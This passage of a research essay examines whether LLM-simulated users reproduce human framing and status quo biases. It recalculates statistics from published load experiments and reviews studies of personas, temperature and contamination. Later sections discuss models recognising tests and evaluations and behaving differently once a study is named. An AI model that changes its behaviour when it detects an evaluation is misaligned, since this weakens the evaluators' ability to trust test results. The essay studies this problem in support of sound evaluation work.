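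About half of them first had a simple conversation of short yes-or-no questions, such as whether they liked pop music. The others had a complex one, in which they compared four musicians, properties, banks or apps, explained their preferences, and had to keep the last item in mind during the choice that followed.

The complex conversation was harder. Pilli and Nallur measured workload with the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire. Participants rated mental demand higher after the complex conversation, by d = 0.85 in the framing study and d = 1.08 in the status quo study. They also rated effort higher, by d = 0.60 and d = 0.77. They took nearly twice as long to reply, about 24 seconds compared with 13 in the framing study and 28 compared with 15 in the status quo study.

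Load may not have been the only thing that changed. People filled in the questionnaire after the conversation ended, so their ratings do not measure their load at the moment of choice. Pilli and Nallur acknowledge this, and add that a complex conversation might also cause boredom, fatigue or distraction. Several rounds of comparing quantities and giving reasons may also have put people in the habit of attending to numbers. That could matter in the goal framing problem, where one group reads a note full of figures about carbon dioxide.

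Pilli and Nallur also excluded people who failed a check on whether they had understood the problem, which is normal practice. But if Hinson and colleagues are right, the people who lose track of the options may be the ones who become more biased under load. The exclusions cannot have hidden much, since only 40 of the 1,256 people recruited for the status quo study failed to recall the scenario.

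The published effect sizes (Cohen's h) were:

| Problem | After simple conversation | After complex conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Risky-choice framing (tunnel accident) | 0.205 | 0.730 |
| Attribute framing (restaurants) | 0.291 | 0.135 |
| Goal framing (car or public transport) | 0.225 | 0.567 |
| Status quo, safety budget | 0.779 | 0.794 |
| Status quo, investment | 0.082 | 0.043 |
| Status quo, college jobs | 0.463 | 0.577 |

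Under load, the risky-choice framing effect rose sharply, from an h of 0.205 to 0.730. When choices are close to evenly split, these values correspond to shifts of about 10 and 36 percentage points. Pilli and Nallur report that load significantly increased risky-choice and goal framing, did not significantly change attribute framing, and did not affect status quo bias. The calculations behind both the reported increases and the reported lack of change look wrong.

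### The rise in framing could be chance

Pilli and Nallur tested each rise with a z value, the change in h divided by its standard error. Values beyond 1.96 are significant at the usual 5% level. They report 3.53 for risky-choice framing and 2.29 for goal framing.

Arithmetic on the published figures, without the raw data, gives much smaller values. The standard error of h for two groups is √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in them. A change in h involves four groups, two for each conversation. In the risky-choice problem the groups had 45, 44, 44 and 44 people, so

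z = (0.730 − 0.205) / √(1/45 + 1/44 + 1/44 + 1/44) = 0.525 / 0.301 = 1.75

For goal framing, with 44 people in each group, z is 0.342 / 0.302, or 1.13. Neither this result nor the one for risky-choice framing is significant. To get values close to the published ones, each group would need about 177 people for risky-choice framing and 176 for goal framing, which are the totals for all four groups combined.

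| Framing problem | Change in h | z, published | z, recalculated | 95% interval for the change, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky-choice | +0.53 | 3.53 | 1.75 | −0.06 to 1.11 |
| Goal | +0.34 | 2.29 | 1.13 | −0.25 to 0.93 |
| Attribute | −0.16 | −1.10 | −0.54 | −0.72 to 0.41 |

Other published numbers point to the same error. For goal framing after the simple conversation, the paper gives a 95% interval of 0.019 to 0.432, which excludes zero, but also a p-value of 0.388, which implies that zero should be well inside the interval. For the safety budget after the simple conversation, Pilli and Nallur's paper on status quo bias gives two intervals, 0.43 to 1.15 and 0.602 to 0.956. The second is about half as wide and matches the method behind the z values.

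The framing effects after the complex conversation remain significant after the correction. For risky-choice framing, the interval becomes 0.31 to 1.15, still well above zero. However, the correction removes the evidence that load enlarged the effect. A significant effect in one condition and an insignificant one in the other do not establish a difference between the conditions, because with two small groups this pattern can easily arise by chance.

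That may be what happened here. The average of the two risky-choice figures is 0.47, close to what much larger studies of the disease problem find without any load. Load may have more than tripled the effect, or it may have done nothing and one figure came out low and the other high. Averaged over all three framing problems, the effect increased by 0.24, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.57. I lean slightly toward a real increase because of the results on time pressure, but the experiment alone does not establish one.

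### Status quo bias and the comparison of retention rates

The status quo figures have a different problem. Pilli and Nallur's hypothesis is about how often the same option is chosen in each of the two status quo arms, but their published h compares two retention rates, the share who keep the first option when it is current and the share who keep the second when that is current.

Comparing two retention rates measures which option people like better, so the rates can be equal however strong the bias is. If everybody keeps whatever they have, both rates are 100% and h is zero. If nobody is biased but 80% of people prefer the first option, the rates are 80% and 20% and h is 1.29. In Samuelson and Zeckhauser's college jobs data from 1988, where 80% kept one job and 79% kept the other, this comparison would give an h of 0.03 instead of 1.26.

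The status quo paper prints the number of people who made each choice, so the intended comparison takes only arithmetic:

| Problem and conversation | Chose the option when it was current | Chose it when the other was current | h, same option | h, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 safety budget, simple | 26 of 51 (51%) | 10 of 73 (14%) | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| 60/40 safety budget, complex | 28 of 59 (47%) | 10 of 64 (16%) | 0.71 | 0.79 |
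| Moderate-risk investment, simple | 43 of 58 (74%) | 12 of 54 (22%) | 1.09 | 0.08 |
| Moderate-risk investment, complex | 41 of 51 (80%) | 12 of 56 (21%) | 1.26 | 0.04 |
| East Coast college job, simple | 49 of 70 (70%) | 27 of 51 (53%) | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| East Coast college job, complex | 50 of 70 (71%) | 28 of 49 (57%) | 0.30 | 0.58 |

The investment problem has the largest bias of the three, although the published figures show almost none. It also meets Pilli and Nallur's criterion for a status quo effect, which is that people choose an option most often when it is current, less often in the neutral version and least often when its rival is current. The college jobs effect shrinks to about a third of a point on the h scale, and neither of its two figures is clearly different from zero. The safety budget effect hardly changes and remains close to the 0.78 from 1988.

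The investment result calls for some caution because the groups had very different shares of women. Among participants who had the simple conversation, 45 of the 58 whose current investment was the moderate-risk company were women, compared with 10 of the 54 whose current investment was the high-risk one. Random assignment would almost never produce such a split. If women in the sample preferred less risk, this imbalance could explain some of the apparent status quo bias.

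However, sex cannot explain the whole gap. If it did, about 94% of women and 6% of men would have to choose the moderate-risk company, which would put the neutral group at about 42%, but 73% of that group chose it. After the complex conversation, the groups were more evenly mixed by sex, yet the gap was slightly larger. Still, groups that differ this much in sex may differ in other ways too, so 1.09 and 1.26 are not reliable benchmarks for a simulated user.

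The recalculation does not change Pilli and Nallur's conclusion about mental load. Under load, the bias fell by 0.13 in the budget problem, rose by 0.17 in the investment problem and fell by 0.05 in the college jobs problem. The average change is almost zero, with a 95% interval of about 0.30 on either side. Pilli and Nallur suspect that a choice between two options was too simple for load to matter, and suggest testing more complicated choices.

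### What load can test for now

The human data only loosely constrain how a simulated user should respond to load. In the risky-choice problem, a simulated user's framing effect could stay the same or triple and still be within the human interval. Only a clear drop or a very large rise would put it outside. Pilli and Nallur chose group sizes large enough to detect a bias, but detecting a change in a bias takes many more people.

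The lack of change in people's status quo bias is more useful. If a simulated user's bias, averaged over the same three problems, rose by 0.6 after a complex conversation, that increase would be well outside the human range. An evaluator could reasonably treat it as a failure, though the doubts about how people ended up in their groups would still apply.

Memory load may also be a poor substitute for the strain that matters most in safety evaluations, where many simulated users play people who are frightened or distressed. In Hinson and colleagues' experiment, remembering an emotional word did not have the same effect as remembering a string of letters. Among people who had to remember a pleasant word, the difference between gain and loss trials appeared only in the second half of the session. Among those who had to remember an unpleasant word, it was present at first and then faded. These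 patterns may not be real, since each group had only about 19 people, but they don't support the assumption that a distressed person chooses like someone trying to remember five letters.

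## Why simulated people are too biased, or not biased at all

Language models that answer framing and status quo tasks in place of people often get the size of the bias wrong. Some simulated participants react to wording several times as strongly as people do, and others hardly react at all. These two failures partly share a cause.

Early results raised hopes that LLMs could simulate people accurately. In 2023 the economist John Horton gave GPT-3 a version of the safety budget problem, and it favored whichever split the prompt presented as the status quo. The same year, Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz reported that GPT-3 showed a framing effect on classic vignettes. In 2024 Luke Hewitt and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments, and the simulated effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85.

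A correlation ignores scale, so simulated effects that are all five times too large correlate with the human ones as well as effects of the right size do. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, a 2026 paper, describes a large replication by Cui and colleagues. GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects in dozens of published experiments, but its effects were often larger than the human ones, and some appeared where the original studies had found none. It reproduced only 46% to 63% of interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another, as mental load might change the strength of a bias.

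### Framing effects in recent models

In November 2026, Chandramouli and Gernand tested six models on the scenarios they had given to students. Each scenario puts 600 units of something at risk, such as people or hectares of forest, and offers a choice between keeping a third for certain and gambling on keeping everything. Unlike the students, the models saw every topic in both wordings, and each model made 120 choices per wording.

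| | Sure option, gain wording | Sure option, loss wording | Gap in points | Cohen's h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 0.8 |
| People, pooled disease-type tasks | 63% | 41% | 22 | 0.4 |

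The human row comes from Kühberger and colleagues' 1999 analysis. It is a better benchmark than the students' 19-point gap, which Chandramouli and Gernand decline to compare with the models because the two tasks differed.

Five of the six models show a framing effect at least twice the usual human size. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the gap between the two wordings is nearly the same in percentage points as it is for people, but the model takes the sure option far more often than people do under both wordings. An evaluator who checked only that gap might accept the model as a realistic simulated user.

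The gaps also depend on phrasing that should not matter. Chandramouli and Gernand compared the original scenarios with two paraphrases that kept the same numbers and the same gain or loss wording. A model's gap varied by 7 to 50 points across these versions, depending on the model.

The gaps also changed in runs where the models could open up to four cards with details about the options. With four cards, GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 4 and Llama 4 Maverick's fell from 79 to 32, but GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66. Most of the details counted against the gamble, so part of the drop may have come from models being pushed toward the sure option rather than becoming less sensitive to wording. A simulated user several messages into a conversation has read more than a short vignette, so the framing effect measured on the vignette alone may not match the effect in the conversation.

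A much broader test also found a large shift, although its meaning is less clear. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) gave 82 models from 11 families a voting game in which anyone who picks A survives and anyone who picks B dies unless enough others also pick B. The models chose B in 4.3% of trials under one wording and 68.8% under the other, a shift of 64.5 percentage points. By model family, the shift ranged from 10 points for DeepSeek to 100 for Mistral.

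Wang and Zhang call the wordings logically equivalent, which is nearly true. But one version states that choosing A guarantees survival, while the other leaves the reader to work that out and stresses that everyone survives if most people choose B. People might also react strongly to that difference. The study is evidence that models are sensitive to wording, but it had no human participants, so it can't show whether models are more sensitive than people.

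Bang, Kim and Min (2026) do compare models with people in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*. They gave models the profiles of real survey respondents, including age, education and party, and simulated an experiment on how news about crime, terrorism, health care or economic stimulus changes views on federal spending. The average effect was 0.10 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary) in people and 0.64 in Qwen3.8-27B, more than six times as large. Yet the model's effects across topics correlated with the human effects at 0.85, the same figure that had looked promising in 2024.

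News framing is looser than the framing in the disease problem, because the stories draw attention to different subjects instead of rewording the same outcome. The overshoot still matters for safety tests, because an assistant is more likely to stress some considerations over others than to give two equivalent descriptions of a gamble.

### Reasoning models and a misleading comparison

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared how 20 models and 360 Americans chose between gambles. The models fell into two groups. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were highly sensitive to whether the amounts were gains or losses. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which developers train to work through problems step by step, were not. People were closer to the reasoning models on this measure.

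The measure does not show that reasoning models make better simulated participants. The loss version of each problem turns winnings into losses, so the outcomes differ between versions. A sensible chooser who prefers the larger gain should then avoid the larger loss. Ge and colleagues therefore count a group as consistent when the share choosing an option as a gain equals the share rejecting it as a loss. By this measure, a group that chooses by coin toss is perfectly consistent. So is a group in which 80% take a sure gain and 20% accept a sure loss, even though this is the classic human pattern in the disease problem.

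A reasoning model and a group of people can get similar consistency scores while choosing quite differently. The reasoning models' choices correlated at 0.86 or more with those of a hypothetical chooser who always maximizes the expected payoff, compared with 0.14 for people's choices. None of the leading models' choices correlated with people's at more than 0.42.

### Status quo and default effects

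There is less evidence on status quo bias in models, and it is mixed. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025) tested several nudges, including labeling one option as the default. The models reacted much more strongly than people, and the gap persisted after standard attempts to make them more humanlike.

*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that wording meant to trigger a bias had a small effect, moving three models' ratings by an average of 2.7 to 7.7 points on a 100-point scale across a large set of decision problems. But this average pools status quo bias with anchoring, sunk costs and neglect of base rates (how common something is to begin with), so the status quo effect alone could be strong or absent.

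Option order can mimic status quo bias, which is a particular concern with models. When Huang and colleagues gave the same models opinion questions, the models picked the first option 77% to 79% of the time, compared with the 37% expected by chance. Pilli and Nallur also gave GPT models the college jobs problem, with prompts that always list the status quo option first, so any status quo bias in those answers may be partly an effect of option order.

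Simulated participants can also have biases that people lack. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026), GPT-4o did not reproduce the human biases and added others, so the simulation led to different findings from the human experiment.

### A thousand copies are not a thousand people

When 63% of people choose the sure option, the split is mostly due to differences between people. Some are cautious, some like to gamble, and a change of wording tips only those who were close to undecided. A thousand samples from one model may vary much less. That alone can produce too much bias, if the new wording tips nearly all of the samples, or no bias, if it tips none.

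Suppose people differ in how strongly they prefer the sure option or the gamble, these preferences follow a bell curve, and loss wording shifts everyone equally toward the gamble. Across the table, the size of that shift stays the same and only the spread of preferences shrinks. Each cell gives the share choosing the sure option under gain wording, then under loss wording.

| Spread of leanings | Group near the tipping point | Group that strongly favors the sure option |
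|---|---|---|
| Same as people | 63% and 41% (22 points) | 93% and 83% (11 points) |
| Half as wide | 75% and 32% (42 points) | 100% and 97% (3 points) |
| A quarter as wide | 91% and 18% (73 points) | 100% and 100% (0 points) |

If the simulated people are all alike and close to the point where they would change their choice, the wording makes them switch almost together, and the framing effect more than triples. If they are all far from that point, nobody switches and the effect disappears. In both columns, the wording influences each simulated person exactly as much as it influences a real one. An evaluator would call the model too biased after seeing the first result and rational after seeing the second, but the lack of variety among the simulated people causes both.

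Bang and colleagues measured how much less political opinions vary among simulated people than among real ones. Among simulated supporters of the same party, the spread of answers was 83% to 91% of the human figure for Qwen3.8-27B, about 60% for Gemma 4, and 41% for GPT-6.1 Sol, which they tested in October 2026. Party membership also explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in simulated answers as in human ones. These percentages may not apply to gambles or job offers, but there is no sign in them that the problem disappears in newer models.

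### Taking the likeliest answer every time

The sampling settings can remove even more variety. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and a setting called temperature determines how closely the sampled answers follow those probabilities. At a temperature of 1 they follow them exactly. At 0 the model always gives the likeliest answer. If p is the probability of the sure option at a temperature of 1, then at temperature T its probability is

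p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

Suppose p is 0.60 under gain wording and 0.45 under loss wording, a shift of 15 points. At a temperature of 0.1, the setting Wang and Zhang used, the probabilities become 0.98 and 0.12, and the shift is 86 points. At a temperature of 0, where Pilli and Nallur got near-unanimous answers to the college jobs problem from GPT-4.1, the shift is 100 points. If both probabilities had been above 0.5, the shift at temperature 0 would have been zero.

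*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a model from late 2026 that returns a choice and a probability for each option instead of writing text. Its choice is the option with the highest probability. On a classic framing problem, Jev chose the sure option over the gamble in 100% of gain trials and 97% of loss trials, so its choices showed almost no framing effect. But the probability it gave the gamble rose by 34 points, from roughly 5% to 40%, when the options were worded as losses. Sampling from those probabilities would have produced a framing effect somewhat larger than most people's.

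An evaluator should therefore record probabilities where a model supplies them. These probabilities are not conclusive, however. On a reworded version of the problem, Jev's probabilities moved about 11 points in the opposite direction, while it chose the sure option every time.

Temperature cannot explain the whole overshoot either, since Chandramouli and Gernand used a temperature of 1 and still found gaps of up to 79 points. Raising it further replaces one error with another. Bang and colleagues found that higher temperatures, instructions to be diverse and invented life stories mainly made each simulated person less consistent. In an existing survey, real people answered the same questions twice, ten days apart, and 8.1% of their answers switched sides. The remedies may make group averages look more human, but on Qwen, personas with these remedies switched sides on 15% to 18% of questions.

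### Training to calculate, and copying what people do

Reasoning training pushes models toward too little bias. Ge and colleagues compared open models that differ mainly in whether they had this training, and measured how reliably each picked the better of two losing gambles. On a scale from 0.01 (close to random) to 1,000, the ordinary version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.01 and the version trained for mathematics scored 403. Two other pairs changed in the same direction. Another difference between the versions could be the cause, but three pairs from two model families are fairly good evidence.

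The same tendency appears when models predict other people's choices. In 2024, Ryan Liu and colleagues asked models to predict which gambles people would choose, and the predictions followed expected payoffs more closely than people's real choices did. A simulated user built on such a model might turn down a misleading offer that would tempt many real customers.

Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, found an extreme case in reading tests. Norwegian pupils aged 8 to 11 answered 69% of the questions correctly. Six models told to answer like a typical fifth grader, who "may not always answer correctly," got 96% to 98% right. The more capable models' results were further from the children's, and random guessing produced a more realistic spread of scores than any of the models.

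Models may lean toward calculation, yet many show stronger framing effects than people do, possibly because they also copy what they have read about people. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B that people preferred one of two currencies of equal value, and the models then preferred it too. The preference weakened as acting on it became more expensive, which suggests that copying and calculation have opposing effects.

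Yechiam and Tarabeih also gave the models papers on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Although the papers described it as a bias, the models adopted it, and did so more strongly when the paper reported a larger effect. This evidence is weaker because the models were instructed to answer using only the information provided, so ignoring the paper would have meant disobeying the prompt.

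Copying could make a simulated participant reproduce the famous 1981 result (h = 1.05) instead of the smaller effects found in later replications. But copying cannot be the only cause of the excess bias, because five of the six models in Chandramouli and Gernand's study showed effects larger than 1.05.

### Personas that change the answer

A persona, which is meant to make a simulated user resemble a particular kind of person, can overwhelm the effect that an evaluator wants to measure. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on a set of invented scenarios. When the prompt included a label for the experiment but no persona, the model chose the sure option 79 percentage points more often under gain wording than under loss wording. A persona low in agreeableness reversed the effect, so that the model chose the sure option 46 points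 more often under loss wording. There is no obvious reason why disagreeable people would take more risks with gains than with losses.

Without the persona label, the model chose the sure option almost every time under both wordings. Adding the label lowered that share to about half under each wording, so it made the model more willing to gamble regardless of framing.

Personas also have different effects in different models. Liu, Shang and Jin (2025), in *CoBRA*, gave four models a pharmacist persona, an economist persona or none. They expected the economist to be less susceptible to framing than the pharmacist, and to differ more from the model with no persona. Only GPT-4o mini met both expectations. In DeepSeek-V3 the economist was more susceptible than the pharmacist. Their version of the disease problem asks which of two descriptions of the same outcome the model prefers, so its numbers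 are not comparable with results from the usual choice between a sure option and a gamble. But the inconsistency between models means that an evaluator who checks a persona on one model cannot assume the check still holds after upgrading to another.

### Giving simulated people lasting differences

The most direct way to restore missing variety is to base each simulated person on a real one. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave a model the transcripts. The agents matched people's answers to a general social survey 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. That is a strong result for attitudes, but it does not show that rewording a choice would affect the agents as it affects the people they simulate. The method also requires a long interview with everyone the evaluator wants to simulate, which is hard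 to arrange for people in a mental health crisis.

Models can be fine-tuned, or trained further, on choices people have made. In 2025 Binz, Schulz and colleagues released Centaur, a Llama model fine-tuned on more than ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments. In almost every experiment, it predicted the choices of people left out of its training better than specialized psychological models did. Critics found that it could still predict choices well after they removed or altered the task instructions, so it may rely heavily on patterns in a person's earlier choices. That would be a serious weakness in a framing task, where only the wording differs and each person chooses only once.

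Bang and colleagues tried a cheaper approach that needs no interviews. They randomly assigned each persona a level of political engagement, a set of values and some lasting disagreements with its party, then adjusted the answers to match published survey totals. With Qwen, the simulated people became almost as consistent over repeated questions as real ones, without becoming as uniform as ordinary personas.

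The improvement on framing was smaller. Qwen's average reaction to the news stories fell from 0.64 standard deviations to between 0.39 and 0.48, and Gemma's fell from 0.45 to 0.31. The average in people was 0.10. Missing variety therefore seems to explain only part of the excess reaction, at least for news framing. Political traits may also be the wrong ones for a set of bias tests, where differences in caution or attachment to the status quo probably matter more.

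### Limiting or tuning the model

Balog and Bakken instead restricted the information the model could use. In their best version, the model first reads the text and writes down at most four facts. The program then removes the text, and the model answers from those facts alone. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, this cut the gap between the simulated and real pupils' average scores from 28.5 percentage points to 3.1. For GPT-5.4, the gap fell only from 28.7 points to 12.9.

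Limiting the Gemini model's memory improved the average much more than the match on individual questions. Question difficulty had a correlation of 0.90 between two groups of real pupils, but only 0.30 between real pupils and the memory-limited model. Choosing the four facts at random worked about as well as choosing the most important ones, so the benefit seems to come from having less information and to have little to do with how a child reads.

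A memory limit might still suit tests of mental load. Removing some of the numbers before the choice would leave the model without them, much as some of Hinson and colleagues' participants lost track of them, so load would at least have a way to affect the choice. But Balog and Bakken tested reading comprehension, not framing, so we don't know whether this would change a framing effect by the right amount.

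Researchers can also set the bias directly. CoBRA, the toolkit that Liu, Shang and Jin built after their persona test, lets a researcher choose a level of framing bias. It measures the simulated person with classic experiments, adjusts the prompt, the model's internal signals or its training, and repeats until the measured level matches the chosen one. Liu and colleagues report consistent behavior across models and temperatures. But a simulator tuned on the disease problem will pass it, which shows only that the tuning worked. An evaluator needs other tasks to find out whether the simulated user resembles people in anything else.

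Some researchers accept that simulations exaggerate effects and use only the order of the results. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes proposals to find the strongest of several interventions this way, and warns that such rankings are coarser than they look. An evaluator could likewise rank assistants by how many simulated users each one sways. But if two assistants both sway nearly every simulated user, they will nearly tie, even when one would sway twice as many real people as the other.

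## Whether the model recognises the experiment

Textbooks and papers have printed the disease problem for more than 40 years, usually with its result, and language models learn from such text. In the results so far, a model may therefore have responded to the task as a famous experiment with a known outcome rather than as a choice about lives, jobs or money. Its answer would then be poor evidence of how it plays a user choosing an insurance plan.

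Psychologists face the same problem with people. Participants who guess the purpose of a study may do what they think the researcher expects, so experimenters usually hide the purpose. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) recounts a 1959 report by Martin Orne in which the effect appeared only in people who could state the hypothesis. Recent language models can detect a test and even infer the task behind it, as *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) notes, so the purpose is harder to hide from them than from people.

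### Recall, a learned script or a real tendency

When a model's training data contains a test or descriptions of it, which is called contamination, a human-looking result has three possible explanations. The model may be repeating the published answer to that particular problem. It may have learned what framing experiments generally find and reproduce that pattern. Or it may have a real tendency to choose differently when the options mention losses, whether or not the problem was in its training data.

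Following a script resembles what OpenAI calls metagaming, a term from tabletop games for using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move inside it.

A single human-looking result cannot show which of these explanations is correct. Barrie and Törnberg made this point in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025), about an experiment in which models playing a matching game settled on shared conventions, as groups of people do. They showed the game's rules to 14 models and asked what the rules resembled. Most models identified a coordination game and gave the best move after a success. In a *Reply* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery and colleagues, who ran the experiment, agree that contamination is an important problem but deny that it explains their result.

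An experimenter can help distinguish the three explanations by varying whether the instructions name the experiment and whether the task uses the famous text or new content with the same structure. The explanations predict different patterns of results across these conditions.

| Explanation | Famous text, unnamed | Famous text, named | New content, unnamed | New content, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
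| Recall of the published answer | Effect | Effect | Little or none | Little or none |
| Learned script | Only if the model recognizes the experiment | Effect | Only if the model recognizes the experiment | Effect |
| Real tendency | Effect | Similar effect | Similar effect | Similar effect |

Recall is easiest to see when the new content ought to change the answer. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) altered a few words in each of 30 descriptions of behavior from studies of moral judgment. For example, cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" became cutting it off "to shave him." On a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), people's average rating of that act rose from −2.9 to 0.5, while GPT-4o mini's went from −3.9 to −3.8. Across all the items, people's ratings moved by an average of 2.20 points and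 those of four models by 0.42 to 1.25. Some of the new items are bizarre (one involves an elderly mosquito), and the models are old, so newer ones may do better. But the same models had matched people almost perfectly on the original wording, as we would expect if they were relying on recall.

### Naming the experiment

Joy Bose ran the four-way comparison for framing in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*. In the named versions, the instructions stated the psychological effect under study, while in the unnamed versions they presented the same task as routine work. For the new content, Bose replaced the disease outbreak with a fictional logistics failure.

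Each version also ran with no persona, with a persona who "values group harmony highly," and with one "comfortable disagreeing with others." The published data contain 41,904 trials from seven experiments. Bose set aside two of these experiments because they did not carry over to language models. The framing experiment used one model, gpt-oss-120B, which gave about 160 answers to each wording in each version.

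The table shows the framing effect in percentage points, with reversed effects as negative numbers.

| Version | No persona | Agreeable persona | Disagreeable persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease problem, unnamed | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Disease problem, named | 62 | 56 | −32 |
| Invented scenario, unnamed | 2 | 4 | −14 |
| Invented scenario, named | 79 | 54 | −46 |

With no persona, the model showed almost no framing effect until the instructions named the experiment, when the effect rose to 62 points. Bose compares this with the 50 points that Tversky and Kahneman found in people in 1981, which makes the model look close to human. But 62 points is almost three times the 22 points found in the later pooled studies.

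Simple recall does not fit this pattern. If the model remembered the published answer, the effect should be strongest on the disease problem, even when the problem isn't named, and should disappear on an invented logistics failure. Instead, the effect persisted with the new content and grew from 62 points to 79. The growth is less certain, because the effect stayed about the same with the agreeable persona.

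A learned script fits much better. A model that has learned that people gamble more under loss wording in framing experiments can reproduce that result with any content once it recognises the type of experiment. This may also explain why one sentence describing a disagreeable personality reversed the effect, since a contrary character who knows what the study expects might do the opposite. But the persona also produced a smaller reversal on the unnamed invented scenario, where there was no stated expectation to defy.

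One objection is that the unnamed versions could not have revealed a real tendency, because the model already chose the sure option nearly every time. The disagreeable persona partly tests this. With it, the model chose the sure option only about half the time, so its choices could have shifted a lot in either direction, but the effect on the disease problem was only 4 points.

The same model followed a unanimous wrong majority in 83.3% of trials when the instructions named the conformity experiment, and in none when they didn't. The 83.3% rate fell to 39.2% on invented content, so recall may play a larger part in conformity than in framing.

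### How far Bose's result reaches

Bose tested framing on one model, with one scenario for each kind of content. The 160 answers per wording show how gpt-oss-120B responds to those two texts, but another invented scenario might produce a framing effect of 30 points or 90. Naming an experiment also doesn't always bring out the expected bias. Bose tested the sunk cost effect, in which people continue a failing project because they have already invested in it. The model showed no such effect in any version, named or unnamed, although descriptions of it are surely common in its training data. A learned script is therefore an explanation for the framing result, but not a general rule about how models behave.

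Bose also proposes giving the model the wrong name for the experiment, a test that nobody seems to have run on these tasks. For example, the instructions could say that a framing task is a study of anchoring. If the framing effect still appears, telling the model that it is in a psychology study may be enough to change its behavior. If the effect disappears, the model probably needs the name to determine which result to produce.

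Other evidence from tasks that don't name the experiment is mixed. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, gave reconstructed experiments to ten models, including gpt-oss-120B. On the framing task, the simulated participants often favored the sure option under both wordings, much as in Bose's unnamed versions. However, Chandramouli and Gernand found large framing effects in six other models without naming the experiment.

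Those six models may have a real tendency that gpt-oss-120B lacks. They all answered directly, whereas gpt-oss-120B is a reasoning model, and Ge and colleagues found that reasoning models are less affected by whether a choice is framed as a gain or a loss. But the six may also have recognized the problem. Chandramouli and Gernand changed the topic in three of their four scenarios but kept the 600 units and the option that saves a third of them for certain, which anyone who has taken a psychology course might recognize.

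### How well models detect tests

*The PIMMUR Principles*, in a version from September 2026, tested whether six recent models could infer the purpose of 576 simulated social experiments from their instructions. The models succeeded in 65.2% of cases. Older models had succeeded in 50.8% in a pilot review of 39 papers, though the pilot's experiments may have been harder to recognize.

Whether models recognized a study depended heavily on its topic. At least half of the models recognized each study based on dividing money, such as the ultimatum game, while about 36% of the cognitive bias studies met that threshold. The 36% figure comes from at most 18 studies, but it suggests that evaluators can still write bias tasks that many models do not recognize.

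Models can also often tell an evaluation from ordinary use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 746 transcripts to 12 models and asked which came from tests and which from real use. They measured how often a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family did best. A model can recognize a test without mentioning it, so its unprompted comments are a poor guide to this ability.

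Claude Sonnet 5, which plays the users in ImpactBench, mentions being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models did, according to Anthropic's system card. Its internal representations also appear to differ between evaluations and real use. Anthropic has so far seen only modest effects of this on the model's behavior. These findings concern Claude Sonnet 5 as an assistant, and nobody knows whether they hold when it plays a user.

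A model can recognize a test without changing its behavior. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also cites evidence that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. Bose's large effects are compatible with this, because naming a famous bias reveals what the tester wants, which a model that knows only that it is being tested would have to guess. Even so, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns readers to interpret an absence of observed failures alongside the findings on evaluation awareness, and the same caution applies to a simulated user that passes a bias test.

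### How a simulator can pass the test and fail in use

Suppose a lenient evaluator checks gpt-oss-120B as a simulated user with a named framing task. The model shows a clear bias in the same direction as people, so the evaluator passes it and then uses it to test the assistant that slants its description of two insurance plans. That conversation doesn't mention a framing study, and the simulated user goes back to ignoring the wording. If the framing effect there is 2 points, as in Bose's unnamed versions, the evaluator will count about 20 users swayed per thousand when the assistant would sway 200 real ones.

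The simulated user in a safety evaluation already has some information about the experiment, because its instructions tell it to play a user and, in ImpactBench, to try to draw out a failure. An evaluator can't remove that information, but can keep it the same in the bias test and the safety test by using the same model, persona, instructions and sampling settings in both. The bias test should add only the choice, with no hint of why it is there. A prompt that asks for humanlike biases belongs in the bias test only if the safety test will also use it.

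### Writing fresh items

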